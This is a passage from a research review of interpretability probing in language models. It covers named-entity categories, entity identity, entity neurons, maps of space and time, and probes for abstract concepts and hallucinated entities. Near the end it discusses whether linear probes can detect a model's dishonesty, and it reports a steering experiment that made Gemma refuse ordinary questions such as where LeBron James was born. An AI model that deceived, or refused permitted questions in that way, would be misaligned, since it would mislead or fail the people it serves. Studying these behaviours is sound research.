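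The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. To avoid favoring methods that scored well by chance, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not improve the average when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes again showed no benefit in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

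In eight tests where the test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the hidden states. One test was to identify politicians among historical figures. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to improve the SAE probe by discarding less relevant features, and concluded that this task needed all eight features they had started with. The paper reports that discarding features increased AUC by 0.077, which appears to be a slip, since the conclusion would only follow if AUC had decreased. If the conclusion is right, no single feature was adequate even for "politician", a much narrower category than "person".

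They also cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating geographic information. So the advantage Fereidouni's team found for SAE features on NER data may not extend to facts about places.

### Finding personal information in messages

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result on a task much closer to NER. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agents. The probes labeled each token as part of a personal name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells interpretability tools and the study led to a deployment of its method.

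For privacy reasons, the training messages were all synthetic, but the test data included real messages in English and Japanese. The probes took as input either the hidden states from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B or the features of an SAE applied to that layer, which had 32,768 features. Goodfire tried several classifiers and kept the best for each type of input. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, worked best on SAE features. XGBoost, which trains each new decision tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, worked best on hidden states. Other baselines were attention probes, which can combine information across tokens, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the team fine-tuned on the same task.

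The SAE probes maintained their recall on real messages better than the other probes did. They did as well as DeBERTa when a prediction had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, but DeBERTa did better when a prediction only had to cover half of the tokens. This looser measure didn't require the right category either, so a name labelled as an address could still count as found.

The SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to do the task. Like Zhao and colleagues, Goodfire concludes that prompting misses information inside the model, but part of the gap must again come from the probe's labelled training data. DeBERTa was also trained on labelled data, and its results show that a good detector doesn't need SAE features.

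Goodfire suggests several reasons why its findings differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests.
- Its SAE had eight features for every neuron, compared with 32 in most earlier work, which may have reduced feature splitting.
- It labelled individual tokens, while the earlier tasks classified whole prompts.
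- Much of its data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

The last of these has some support. On synthetic data, SAE probes did better than ordinary ones in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. The comparison isn't direct, because the Japanese test used a different SAE and version of Llama. But the English result agrees with the results on the 113 tasks, so SAE features may help mainly when a probe faces unfamiliar data in a language that the model handles less well.

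Goodfire describes the features behind its probe as very interpretable but doesn't report what they were. The random forest may have used one feature for personal names in general or combined hundreds for particular kinds of name, and the F1 could be the same in both cases.

### One "person" concept or many narrower ones

A linear probe can also build a general label out of narrow parts. Suppose a model adds one vector to the hidden state for footballers, $d_1$, another for politicians, $d_2$, and a third for musicians, $d_3$. For cities it adds $d_4$, and for rivers $d_5$. All the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A probe with the weights

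$$w = d_1 + d_2 + d_3 - d_4 - d_5$$

gives every person a score of 1 and every place a score of −1. Its F1 is 100%, yet the states of footballers, politicians and musicians share nothing that places lack. The only thing that groups them together is the probe, which learned to do so from the labels.

Testing on unseen names wouldn't reveal this, because those names could belong to the same kinds of people as the names in the training data. A better test would leave a whole kind of person out of the probe's training data. If the probe were trained only on footballers, politicians and places, its weights would be $d_1 + d_2 - d_4 - d_5$, and every musician would score zero. But if the model also added a shared vector *p* to every person's state, the probe could learn to use *p* and so recognise musicians as people. A researcher could repeat the test, leaving out each kind of person in turn,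 and use clusters like Dalvi's to define the kinds.

There is better evidence so far that a "person" label can be assembled from narrower features than that the model has one general "person" concept. Clusters and SAE features are often narrower than NER categories. The meaningful mergers in Dalvi's clusters suggest that some broader groupings exist too, so a model may well have both. But none of these studies isolated a component shared by the representations of all kinds of people and then showed that the model uses it.

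Even if the hidden states at one layer contain only narrow features, the model may combine them later. A neuron in the next feedforward network could add up the footballer, politician and musician directions, as the probe does. If later layers used that neuron's output, the general category would be part of the model's own computation. Researchers could look for this by suppressing the neuron and checking whether the model's pronoun predictions get worse after all three kinds of name.

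## Does the model represent the individual entity as well as its category?

An NER probe labels "Marie Curie" as a person, the same label it gives every footballer and senator in the corpus. The label doesn't show whether the model connects "Marie Curie" with "Madame Curie", or whether it distinguishes her from her daughter Irène when a text says only "Curie". It also doesn't show whether the model can recall anything about her, since an invented name would get the same label.

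Researchers have tested for this missing information in several ways, mostly with left-to-right models. They usually read the hidden state at a name's last token.

### Do mentions of one entity cluster together?

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two difficulties. A name can be ambiguous, like "Obama", which may mean Barack or Michelle. An entity can also have several names, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for the same team.

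They measure a name's ambiguity by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$p_i$ is the share of the name's occurrences that refer to entity *i*. If "Oxford" meant the city half the time and the university the other half, *H* would be 1 bit. If it meant the city 95% of the time and the university 5%, *H* would be 0.29 bits.

To measure variability, they take every pair of names for an entity, count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer name. Turning "Obama" into "Barack Obama" takes seven edits, and the longer name has 12 characters, so the pair scores 0.58. An entity's variability is the average score of its pairs.

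Sakata and colleagues used about 160,000 sentences from a dataset that links each name to its entity. They gave each sentence to the model twice in a row and recorded the hidden state at the name in the second copy, so that this vector could reflect words after the name. For each entity, they averaged these vectors to find a centre and formed a cluster around it. Purity is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's vectors that fall inside the cluster. They combined the two into an F1 score, as NER researchers do with precision and recall.

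The summary score is the area under the curve of F1 against difficulty, which is roughly an average F1 over easy and hard names. The five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, scored 0.8–0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66–0.8 for variable ones. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 in the word vectors to 0.87 at layer 8. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start and clearly separate by layer 8. Static word vectors can't distinguish the two, because the word "Georgia" always has the same vector.

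Names with almost no letters in common, such as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" for the same basketball team, were harder. Llama-2 7B's F1 in such cases was about 0.5.

In thousands of dimensions, even random vectors score well on this measure, so Sakata and colleagues first used linear discriminant analysis to reduce each hidden state to 20 numbers. This method uses the entity labels to choose the directions that best separate the entities, which makes the test closer to a linear probe than to the label-free clustering that Dalvi and colleagues applied to BERT. Sakata and colleagues reduced the static vectors in the same way but not the random ones, so the random baseline can't show how much separation the reduction creates by itself.

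Identity was easiest to decode about a fifth of the way through the models' layers, whereas EMBER's typing probe usually worked best between half and three-quarters of the way through. It would be odd if a model identified which person "Curie" was long before it identified her as a person. The repeated sentences may explain the difference, because by the second copy the model had already processed the name and its full context.

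To look for effects on the output, Sakata and colleagues also had Llama-2 7B complete sentences about organisations, such as "X was founded in", replacing X with different names for the same organisation. The most common answer made up an average of 71% of answers for 20 organisations whose alternative names were similar to each other, and 39% for 20 whose names were very different. Confusion between entities could explain the gap, but so could the obscurity of some names.

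In a more direct test, the researchers put the hidden state for a name such as "San Diego" into a question asking whether an unknown X was San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly up to 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the clustering score, which measures how well an entity's states are separated, had a correlation of only 0.18 with accuracy. The hidden states clearly help to identify entities, but the clustering score is a poor predictor of how well the model can use them.

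### Regenerating a name from one vector

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski test identity by asking a model to write out a name from a single hidden state. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the hidden state at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower".
2. Feed that vector back into the model in place of a word, together with a trained vector that prompts the model to write the name.
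3. Compare the output with the original name, and count only exact matches.

The model's own weights stay fixed. The names come from CoNLL-2003, without their categories. In one version the model receives only the two vectors, and in the other it also receives the original text, which it can copy from. The table gives the share of exact matches for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Random three-token sequences from the same text serve as a control.

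| What the model had to write | From the vector alone | With the original text |
|---|---|---|
| A name | About 65% | 93% |
| A random sequence of three tokens | 9% | 19% |

Whether the model could recover a whole name from its last token's state depended more on how often the name occurred in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, than on how many tokens it had. To write "Mandelbrot", for example, the model has to recover "Mand", "el" and "bro" from the state at "t" alone. The state in the middle layers was usually enough for frequent names but usually not for rare ones, though the model could still copy rare names accurately when it had the text. The last token's state doesn't need to contain the whole name if attention can retrieve the earlier tokens, so a probe on that state may miss information about rare entities that the model has available elsewhere.

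Random sequences are too weak a control for the gap between them and names to be strong evidence that models represent entities in a specific way, as Morand and colleagues take it to be. The start of a name is often easy to guess from its last token. For example, a reader of 1996 news stories who saw only "Hussein" might well guess "Saddam Hussein". The words before a random token are much less predictable. Even the last token's word vector, which contains nothing about the preceding tokens, gave 33% exact matches, partly because 13% of the names are only one token long. Common phrases that aren't names, such as "on the other hand", would make a fairer control.

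Writing out "Marie Curie" also shows only that the vector preserves her name. Under exact matching, "New York City" is wrong if the original text said "NYC", although both names refer to the same place. Two further experiments test more directly for a representation of the entity itself.

Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to convert a landmark's hidden state into its country's hidden state. They used only landmarks whose country the model could already name. Given the converted state, the model wrote the correct country for 74% of the test landmarks. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to regenerate but the country harder to recover, so the vector that best preserves a name doesn't necessarily contain the most information about the entity.

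The other experiment, the Entity Lens, applies the trained prompt to every token at every layer. For the words "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Paris" at "Lights" in the upper layers and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" in the top layer, though neither name was in the text. This is consistent with the model representing the entities behind the words, but a few striking examples can't show how often it happens.

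### Names that the text never mentions

If a model represents Marie Curie apart from her name, then "the physicist who discovered polonium" should produce a hidden state similar to the one her name produces. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested this on 200 common nouns for concrete things, so the results are only indirect evidence about named entities. He gave three small models a description that didn't contain the noun, followed by "This object is called", and recorded the hidden state at "called".

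He then compared that state with the states for the correct noun and ten other nouns about equally familiar to the model. The score was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct noun is the closest match, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. At the best layer, the average score was 0.76 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.90 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.91 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.27 for random guessing.

Copying the states into another prompt gave a less impressive result. Copying the states of all the description's tokens made the correct noun far more probable, but that comes close to copying the description itself. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied only the state at "called", from a layer halfway through the network, the noun's probability was typically 6–16% higher than with a state from another object's description. When the other object was similar, the probability was no higher.

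Three-quarters of the way through the layers, the gains were much larger. Even compared with using a similar object's description, the correct noun became about twice as probable in the two smaller models and about 70 times as probable in Phi-3-mini. At that depth, though, the model may just be preparing its next word. The study therefore gives good evidence that a description moves the hidden state towards the right name, but only weak evidence that a single state in the middle layers determines which object is being described.

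He also tested whether a model that fails to produce a noun still has a stable state for the object, by comparing its states for a description and a paraphrase of it. When Phi-3-mini failed to name an object but could pick out its description, the two states matched about as well as they did for objects it could name. In SmolLM2 they seemed to match less well in such cases, but that difference did not appear in all his robustness checks.

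### Familiarity is not identity

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) use "entity recognition" to mean detecting whether the model can recall facts about an entity, which is quite different from NER. The table uses some of their examples to show how this differs from assigning a category.

| Name | NER category | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | Person | Known |
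| Wilson Brown, an invented player | Person | Unknown |
| *12 Angry Men* | Work of art | Known |
| *20 Angry Men*, an invented film | Work of art | Unknown |

Ferrando and colleagues sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown entities by asking Gemma 2 for facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They excluded entities that fell in between. This method inevitably mislabels some entities, because a model can correctly guess facts it hasn't learned.

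They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that separated the two groups. For each feature *j*, the score for known entities is

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown entities that activate the feature at the name's last token. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction. For each feature, they took its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest result. This procedure favours features that ignore the category. The best features were in the middle layers, and the one for unknown entities activated on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan".

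These features also affected the output. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it normally refused to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction to its hidden states raised the refusal rate to almost 100% and made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model invented a date of birth for Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

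The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the model was working far outside its normal range. Removing the direction is a better test of what the model normally does. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The model evidently uses this direction when it declines to answer.

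However, the known-entity feature carries no information about who or what the entity is. LeBron James and *12 Angry Men* both activate it. A model could have this feature and still be unable to tell one basketball player from another.

Recognizing a name doesn't guarantee correct facts about it either. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models on well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Measures of how the activations were spread out separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Yet that model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 well-known athletes, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, did so for 19. With more lenient marking, the numbers were 6 and 33. The activation measures were also no better than the model's uncertainty about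 the first word of its answer at predicting whether the answer would be right.

### Neurons for single entities

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds to one particular person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar neurons in language models. The neurons they studied are units inside the feedforward networks, not components of the hidden state.

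They chose 200 popular entities and placed each one in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They ranked every neuron by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where *z* is the neuron's activation at the name's last token, standardised against its activations on general prompts. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks about it. The top neuron became the candidate "entity cell". In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of its 28 layers.

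Some neuron will rank highest for any entity, so a top ranking doesn't by itself show that the neuron represents that entity. To test the candidates, Yona and colleagues reversed a neuron's activation and checked whether the model lost its ability to recall facts about only that entity. When they set the Obama neuron to −3 times its normal activation, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996.

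Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this and related checks. The 69 that failed included those for George Washington, Mark Twain, Berlin and China. Candidates for people passed less often (26 of 48) than those for places (56 of 82). The model may still represent George Washington, with the information spread over many neurons.

Yona and colleagues then tested whether a neuron could supply the facts without the name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activations for all the entities, and switched on one neuron. They used the 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, and counted the model as correct if the right answer's first token was among its five most probable. The model was correct 63% of the time with the right neuron switched on, and 2% of the time with a different entity's neuron or with the average activations alone. The 63%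 is probably somewhat high, because they switched the neuron on at nine different strengths for each entity and kept the best result.

The Obama neuron was also the top candidate for most misspellings of his name, and the Paris neuron for the city's name in other scripts. This is hard to explain if the neurons only detect particular tokens. But in the full list, "Madrid" has the same neuron as "Atlético de Madrid", which is a football club, and "Troy" has the same neuron as "Helen of Troy", who is a person. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" also share one. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the neurons at the end of the name. The last word can't be the whole explanation, because "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons. Still, some entity cells probably respond to a word and its associations rather than to one entity.

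The results were much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 candidates passed the first set of checks and how many of those could also restore facts about a missing name.

| Model | Passed the suppression checks | Also restored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

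Even in Qwen2.5-7B, only 75 of 200 very popular entities passed both tests, 74 of them with a single neuron. The experiment shows that one neuron can sometimes give a model access to much of what it has learned about an individual, but it gives no reason to expect such a neuron for most entities, or for any entity in most models.

### Reading places and dates from names

Another approach is to decode facts about an entity from its name alone. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), ran the names of places and historical figures through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state to predict a place's latitude and longitude or the year of a person's death. Because the answers are numbers rather than categories, they used ridge regression:

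$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

*A* holds the hidden states and *Y* the correct numbers. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for. R² is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect probe. On names that weren't in the probes' training data, R² was 0.88–0.91 for coordinates and 0.79–0.84 for year of death. They concluded that the models learn more than superficial statistics, and described their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

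*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Neighbouring places share a language, a climate and institutions, so texts describe them in similar words. A probe could then estimate where a place is from the words that tend to occur near its name. For example, the static vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for places further west are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities.

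He tested this by training the same kind of probe on static vectors. Some are word vectors, which he averaged over the words in each name. Others come from Wikipedia2Vec, which also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so two people with the same name have different vectors. The table covers places and people that have an article vector.

| Vectors | Latitude and longitude, R² | Typical error | Year of death, R² | Typical error |
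|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 and 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors do about as well as Pythia-2.8B on R² for places and as Llama-2-7B for dates, but both language models have clearly lower typical error for places. The vectors have an advantage over a language model because someone has already identified the entity for them and because they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that associations between words and entities can be enough, not as a fair competitor.

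He next asked how much of the score depends on an entity's exact position. Always guessing the average coordinates for a place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the models. Knowing only the century of each person's death would give an R² of almost exactly 1. A high score is therefore possible without any information that distinguishes Lyon from Marseille. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death was 0.12.

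Places in the same country form a category, one narrower than "location". Much of what looks like a fact about an individual place may therefore only show which smaller group it belongs to. BERT's representation of places similarly contained narrow clusters such as "places in Germany".

One of Barenholtz's controls suggests that the hidden states contain more detail than these correlations imply. He removed everything in Llama-2-7B's states that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Training did little to make the original probe use this finer information, because getting the country right reduced its error much more. When he also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. For dates, by contrast, very little information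 about differences within a century remained.

Barenholtz also tested whether the probes worked on whole continents and historical periods left out of their training data. He left out each of five continents in turn. For the omitted continents, every type of vector gave a negative R², meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When he left out historical periods, the static vectors again had negative scores, but Pythia-2.8B scored 0.11 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.19.

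The probe's failure on continents left out of its training is a serious problem for the claim that a linear probe has found a single map of the world. The model could still have such a map, because a probe trained on the other continents may rely on clues to particular countries even if the model's states also contain something more general. Barenholtz doesn't claim to have ruled out a map, and he tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, while the original study tested models with up to 70 billion parameters.

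The dispute is also narrower than the question of whether models represent individual entities. Barenholtz's article vectors do better than averaged words because each is specific to one place or person. To do as well from the name alone, a language model has to work out which entity the name probably refers to and recover some of that entity's associations. To test whether the model also has a map, Barenholtz proposes using places whose locations differ from what their names and usual associations would suggest. Paris, Texas, would be one example.

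## Do findings about named entities hold for more abstract concepts?

Researchers can study what a model represents about a person or a city by looking at the place in the text where the name appears, but concepts such as envy, democracy and dishonesty often aren't tied to a particular word. "Do you wonder that I want to wear his Olympic gold medal" expresses envy, but no single word in it means envy, and a reader could reasonably call it ambition instead. Findings about entity categories may not hold for such concepts, and researchers have only begun to check.

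### Five differences from entity categories

An NER label applies to particular tokens, but envy, like the sentiment of a film review, applies to a whole passage. A researcher studying envy therefore has to choose which hidden states to read, and that choice can change which layer looks best. EMBER's typing probes read the hidden state at a name, so the layers where they worked best are a poor guide to which layers to probe for envy.

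People also agree less about labels for abstract concepts. The annotators compared at MUC-6 agreed almost completely about named entities. When four people judged whether short texts expressed ambition or envy, their Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges) was 0.75, which leaves plenty of disputed cases. Disagreement limits how accurate any probe can be, so a lower score for envy than for "person" might reflect inconsistent labels rather than a weaker representation. Dishonesty is even harder to label, because the correct label depends on what the speaker believed, which the text may not reveal.

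Some abstract concepts have typical words, such as "vote" and "election" for democracy, and a linear probe can add up these clues. But a skilful lie uses the same words as an honest statement, so the finding that a weighted sum recovers entity categories may not hold for dishonesty. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers, one for whether the speaker asserts something (1 or 0) and one for whether the speaker believes it (1 or 0). The honest cases are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the dishonest ones are (1, 0) and (0, 1). No weighted sum with a cut-off separates the two groups. A linear probe can detect dishonesty only if the model has already compared the two numbers and stored the result.

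A name's category usually depends on the name and its sentence, but a character's envy may depend on a rival who appeared several pages earlier. A model could keep a running record of the envy in its hidden states, or it could use attention to retrieve the clues from earlier tokens when they are relevant. In the second case, no single hidden state would contain the concept, and evidence about neurons, directions and clusters at names would be a poor guide to how the model stores envy.

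The last difference is in the negative cases, which matter most for erasure. A name that doesn't refer to a person refers to a place, an organisation or one of a few other things, but a text without envy can be about anything, so the choice of negatives affects what a researcher erases. Suppose hidden states have one component for sentiment and one for envy. Envious texts average (−2, 1), cheerful texts without envy (2, 0), and sad texts without envy (−2, 0). If the researcher uses the cheerful texts as negatives, mean projection removes the direction (−4, 1), which is mostly sentiment. The gap between sad and cheerful texts shrinks from 4 to about 1, while the gap between envious and sad texts only shrinks from 1 to 0.97. If the model then performed worse, it would seem to have been using envy when it had mostly been using sentiment. With the sad texts as negatives, the removed direction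 would be (0, 1), which is envy alone.

### Probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy

The closest counterpart to an NER probing study for abstract concepts is *What are They Thinking?* (May 2026). Drawing on prototype theory, it defines a concept by a set of features that determine what belongs to it. In psychology, prototype theory usually makes membership a matter of degree, so that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In practice, though, the study treats each text as either expressing the concept or not.

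The team started with 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books. For each concept, they gave GPT-4o a definition and asked it to write pairs of texts that copied a passage's sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one pair is "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". The team used prompts that discouraged giveaway words, such as "vote" for democracy and "jealous" for envy. GPT-4o then relabelled every text, using a prompt the team had refined until the model's labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time. The team kept a pair only if its two texts received opposite labels. The number of examples left per concept ranged from 8,296 for investigation to 15,350 for envy.

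They trained linear probes on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The table gives the accuracy for ambition on Llama-3-8B, using the state at the last token. Guessing would score 50%. To shrink the probe, they first reduced each state to the directions along which the states for the original passages varied most.

| Layer (of 32) | 20 parameters | 40 parameters | 80 parameters | 4,096 parameters |
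|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| 15 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| 32 | 73 | 84 | 88 | 92 |

A linear probe can thus decode ambition from these texts fairly well, and the results for the other concepts and models were similar. The paper's claim that small probes keep good accuracy holds at the top layer, but at layer 15, shrinking the probe to 80 parameters raises the error rate from 9% to 20%.

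As another control, the team scrambled the training labels (or the input tokens) and tested the probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50%, and the team concluded that the probes hadn't learned the concepts by themselves. The scrambled-label test can't show that, because the scrambled labels carry no information about the correct ones. Even an enormous probe that memorised every scrambled label would score 50% on the original test set. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this problem by keeping each word's random label the same in training and testing.

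Words typical of a concept explain much of the success. A probe on the average of the word vectors, before any layer had added context, reached 87% for ambition, while a probe on the last token's vector at the same layer reached about 50%. Whether the word vectors "contain" ambition therefore depends on whether the researcher averages them or uses only the last one, a choice that doesn't arise when the label belongs to a one-token name.

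To test longer contexts, the team generated 50 stories for each concept. Each story has three paragraphs of ten sentences, joined by two transition sentences, and only the transitions express the concept. At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's average output rose above its cut-off during the transitions and fell below it afterwards. When the team instead gave the probe an average of the states of all the tokens so far, the pattern disappeared. The team took this as evidence that the model does more than a bag of words (an unordered list) could. But averaging over a whole story inevitably dilutes two sentences out of 32. A fair comparison would average the word vectors in the current sentence alone, and the output might well have risen and fallen in that case too.

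The labels show how hard it is to find clear negative examples. "Residents have every right to be heard" comes from a positive example of democracy, while "The residents have every right to express concern" comes from a negative one. The rest of each passage may justify the different labels, but the distinction is subtle. GPT-4o wrote and labelled both the training and the test texts, so the probes also learned how GPT-4o makes that distinction. The paper acknowledges that test accuracy may therefore overstate how well the probes would do on truly unseen data. It did not test whether the models use the concepts.

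### One label set for names and common nouns

A smaller change would be to keep the same categories but test common nouns instead of names. Concept and Named Entity Recognition (CNER), which Martinelli and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this possible because its 29 categories cover both names, such as "Obama", "Rome" and "Moby Dick", and common nouns, such as "president", "city" and "whale". The categories include person, location, event, plant, relation and supernatural. CNER uses "concept" in yet another sense, to mean what a common noun refers to.

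A researcher could train a "person" probe on names alone and test it on nouns like "president", where it couldn't rely on familiar names, typical surnames or capital letters. Success would suggest that the model's states for Obama and for an unnamed president share something, which ordinary NER data can't test. The researcher would still need a baseline of static word vectors, since "president" refers to a person in almost any sentence.

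CNER could also separate the effect of abstractness from the effect of having no span. A relation is more abstract than a plant, but CNER labels specific words for both, and the examples can come from the same corpus. If probes for "relation" needed later layers or a non-linear form while probes for "plant" did not, the difference couldn't come from uncertainty about which token to read. However, CNER can't test concepts that have no span. In the sentence about the Olympic medal, it would label the medal but not the envy.

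In *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics*, Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli (2026) use CNER to find out which kinds of thing coreference systems handle badly. Their results also show how much ordinary NER leaves out. They labelled the mentions in three coreference corpora, then gave all mentions of the same thing, including pronouns, the most common label among them. With CNER, about 90% of mentions ended up with a category. A standard four-category NER system covered only 53% in OntoNotes, 30% in LitBank, a corpus of fiction, and 23% in PreCo, which has simple everyday vocabulary.

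Their corpora would be a poor source of abstract examples, though. In OntoNotes, 58,153 mentions were labeled "person" and only 15 were labeled "relation". A manual check on LitBank found that 90% of the assigned labels were correct, but 83% of the mentions in LitBank are people, so the check is little evidence of accuracy on the rarer categories.

### Fabricated names

Researchers can also study named entities but probe for a different property. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect when a name, date or citation in a model's answer is fabricated. They chose entities over whole claims for much the same reason that probing researchers chose NER. An entity occupies specific tokens and can be checked as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may take a whole sentence to state.

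They had models write long factual answers, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as fabricated. These labels are noisier than NER labels. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test on Wikipedia passages with deliberate errors, the system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

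The probe is linear and reads each token's state at a layer 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". The table compares the linear probes with the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. One of these, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The table reports AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

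| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: uncertainty | Llama-3.3-70B: probe | Llama-3.3-70B: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

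The probes' training data included some TriviaQA answers, but no medical or mathematical ones. The probes transferred to medical text with no loss in performance. They also detected wrong mathematical solutions that contained no fabricated entities. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may be detecting a broader signal of correctness.

The evidence from mathematics is weaker than it looks. On the smaller model, the probe did no better than semantic entropy. Also, a solution's score was the maximum over all its tokens, which tends to rise with the number of tokens. If the wrong solutions were longer on average, length could explain part of the result.

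Transfer also depended on the direction. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of specially trained probes on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many examples they had. If a probe can perform that much worse when the property and method stay the same and only the surrounding text changes, a finding about "person" in news sentences is weak support for a claim about envy in a novel.

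Many factual errors involve no invented entity. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false even though the person and the city are both real. Obeso and colleagues call such errors the core limitation of their approach. Their labelling system sometimes handled them by marking a longer phrase, such as "at his residence in San Diego". This blurred the clear boundaries that had made entities attractive.

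Fabrication is also different from dishonesty, since a model may produce a false name without representing it as false. The team also trained probes together with small adapters that modify the model's weights, and ran each model on answers that other models had written. AUC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. A Llama model reading another model's text did not invent the names in it, so the probe must be detecting something about the text itself, perhaps how well a name fits what Llama has learned. That is closer to the familiarity that Ferrando and colleagues studied than to an intention to deceive.

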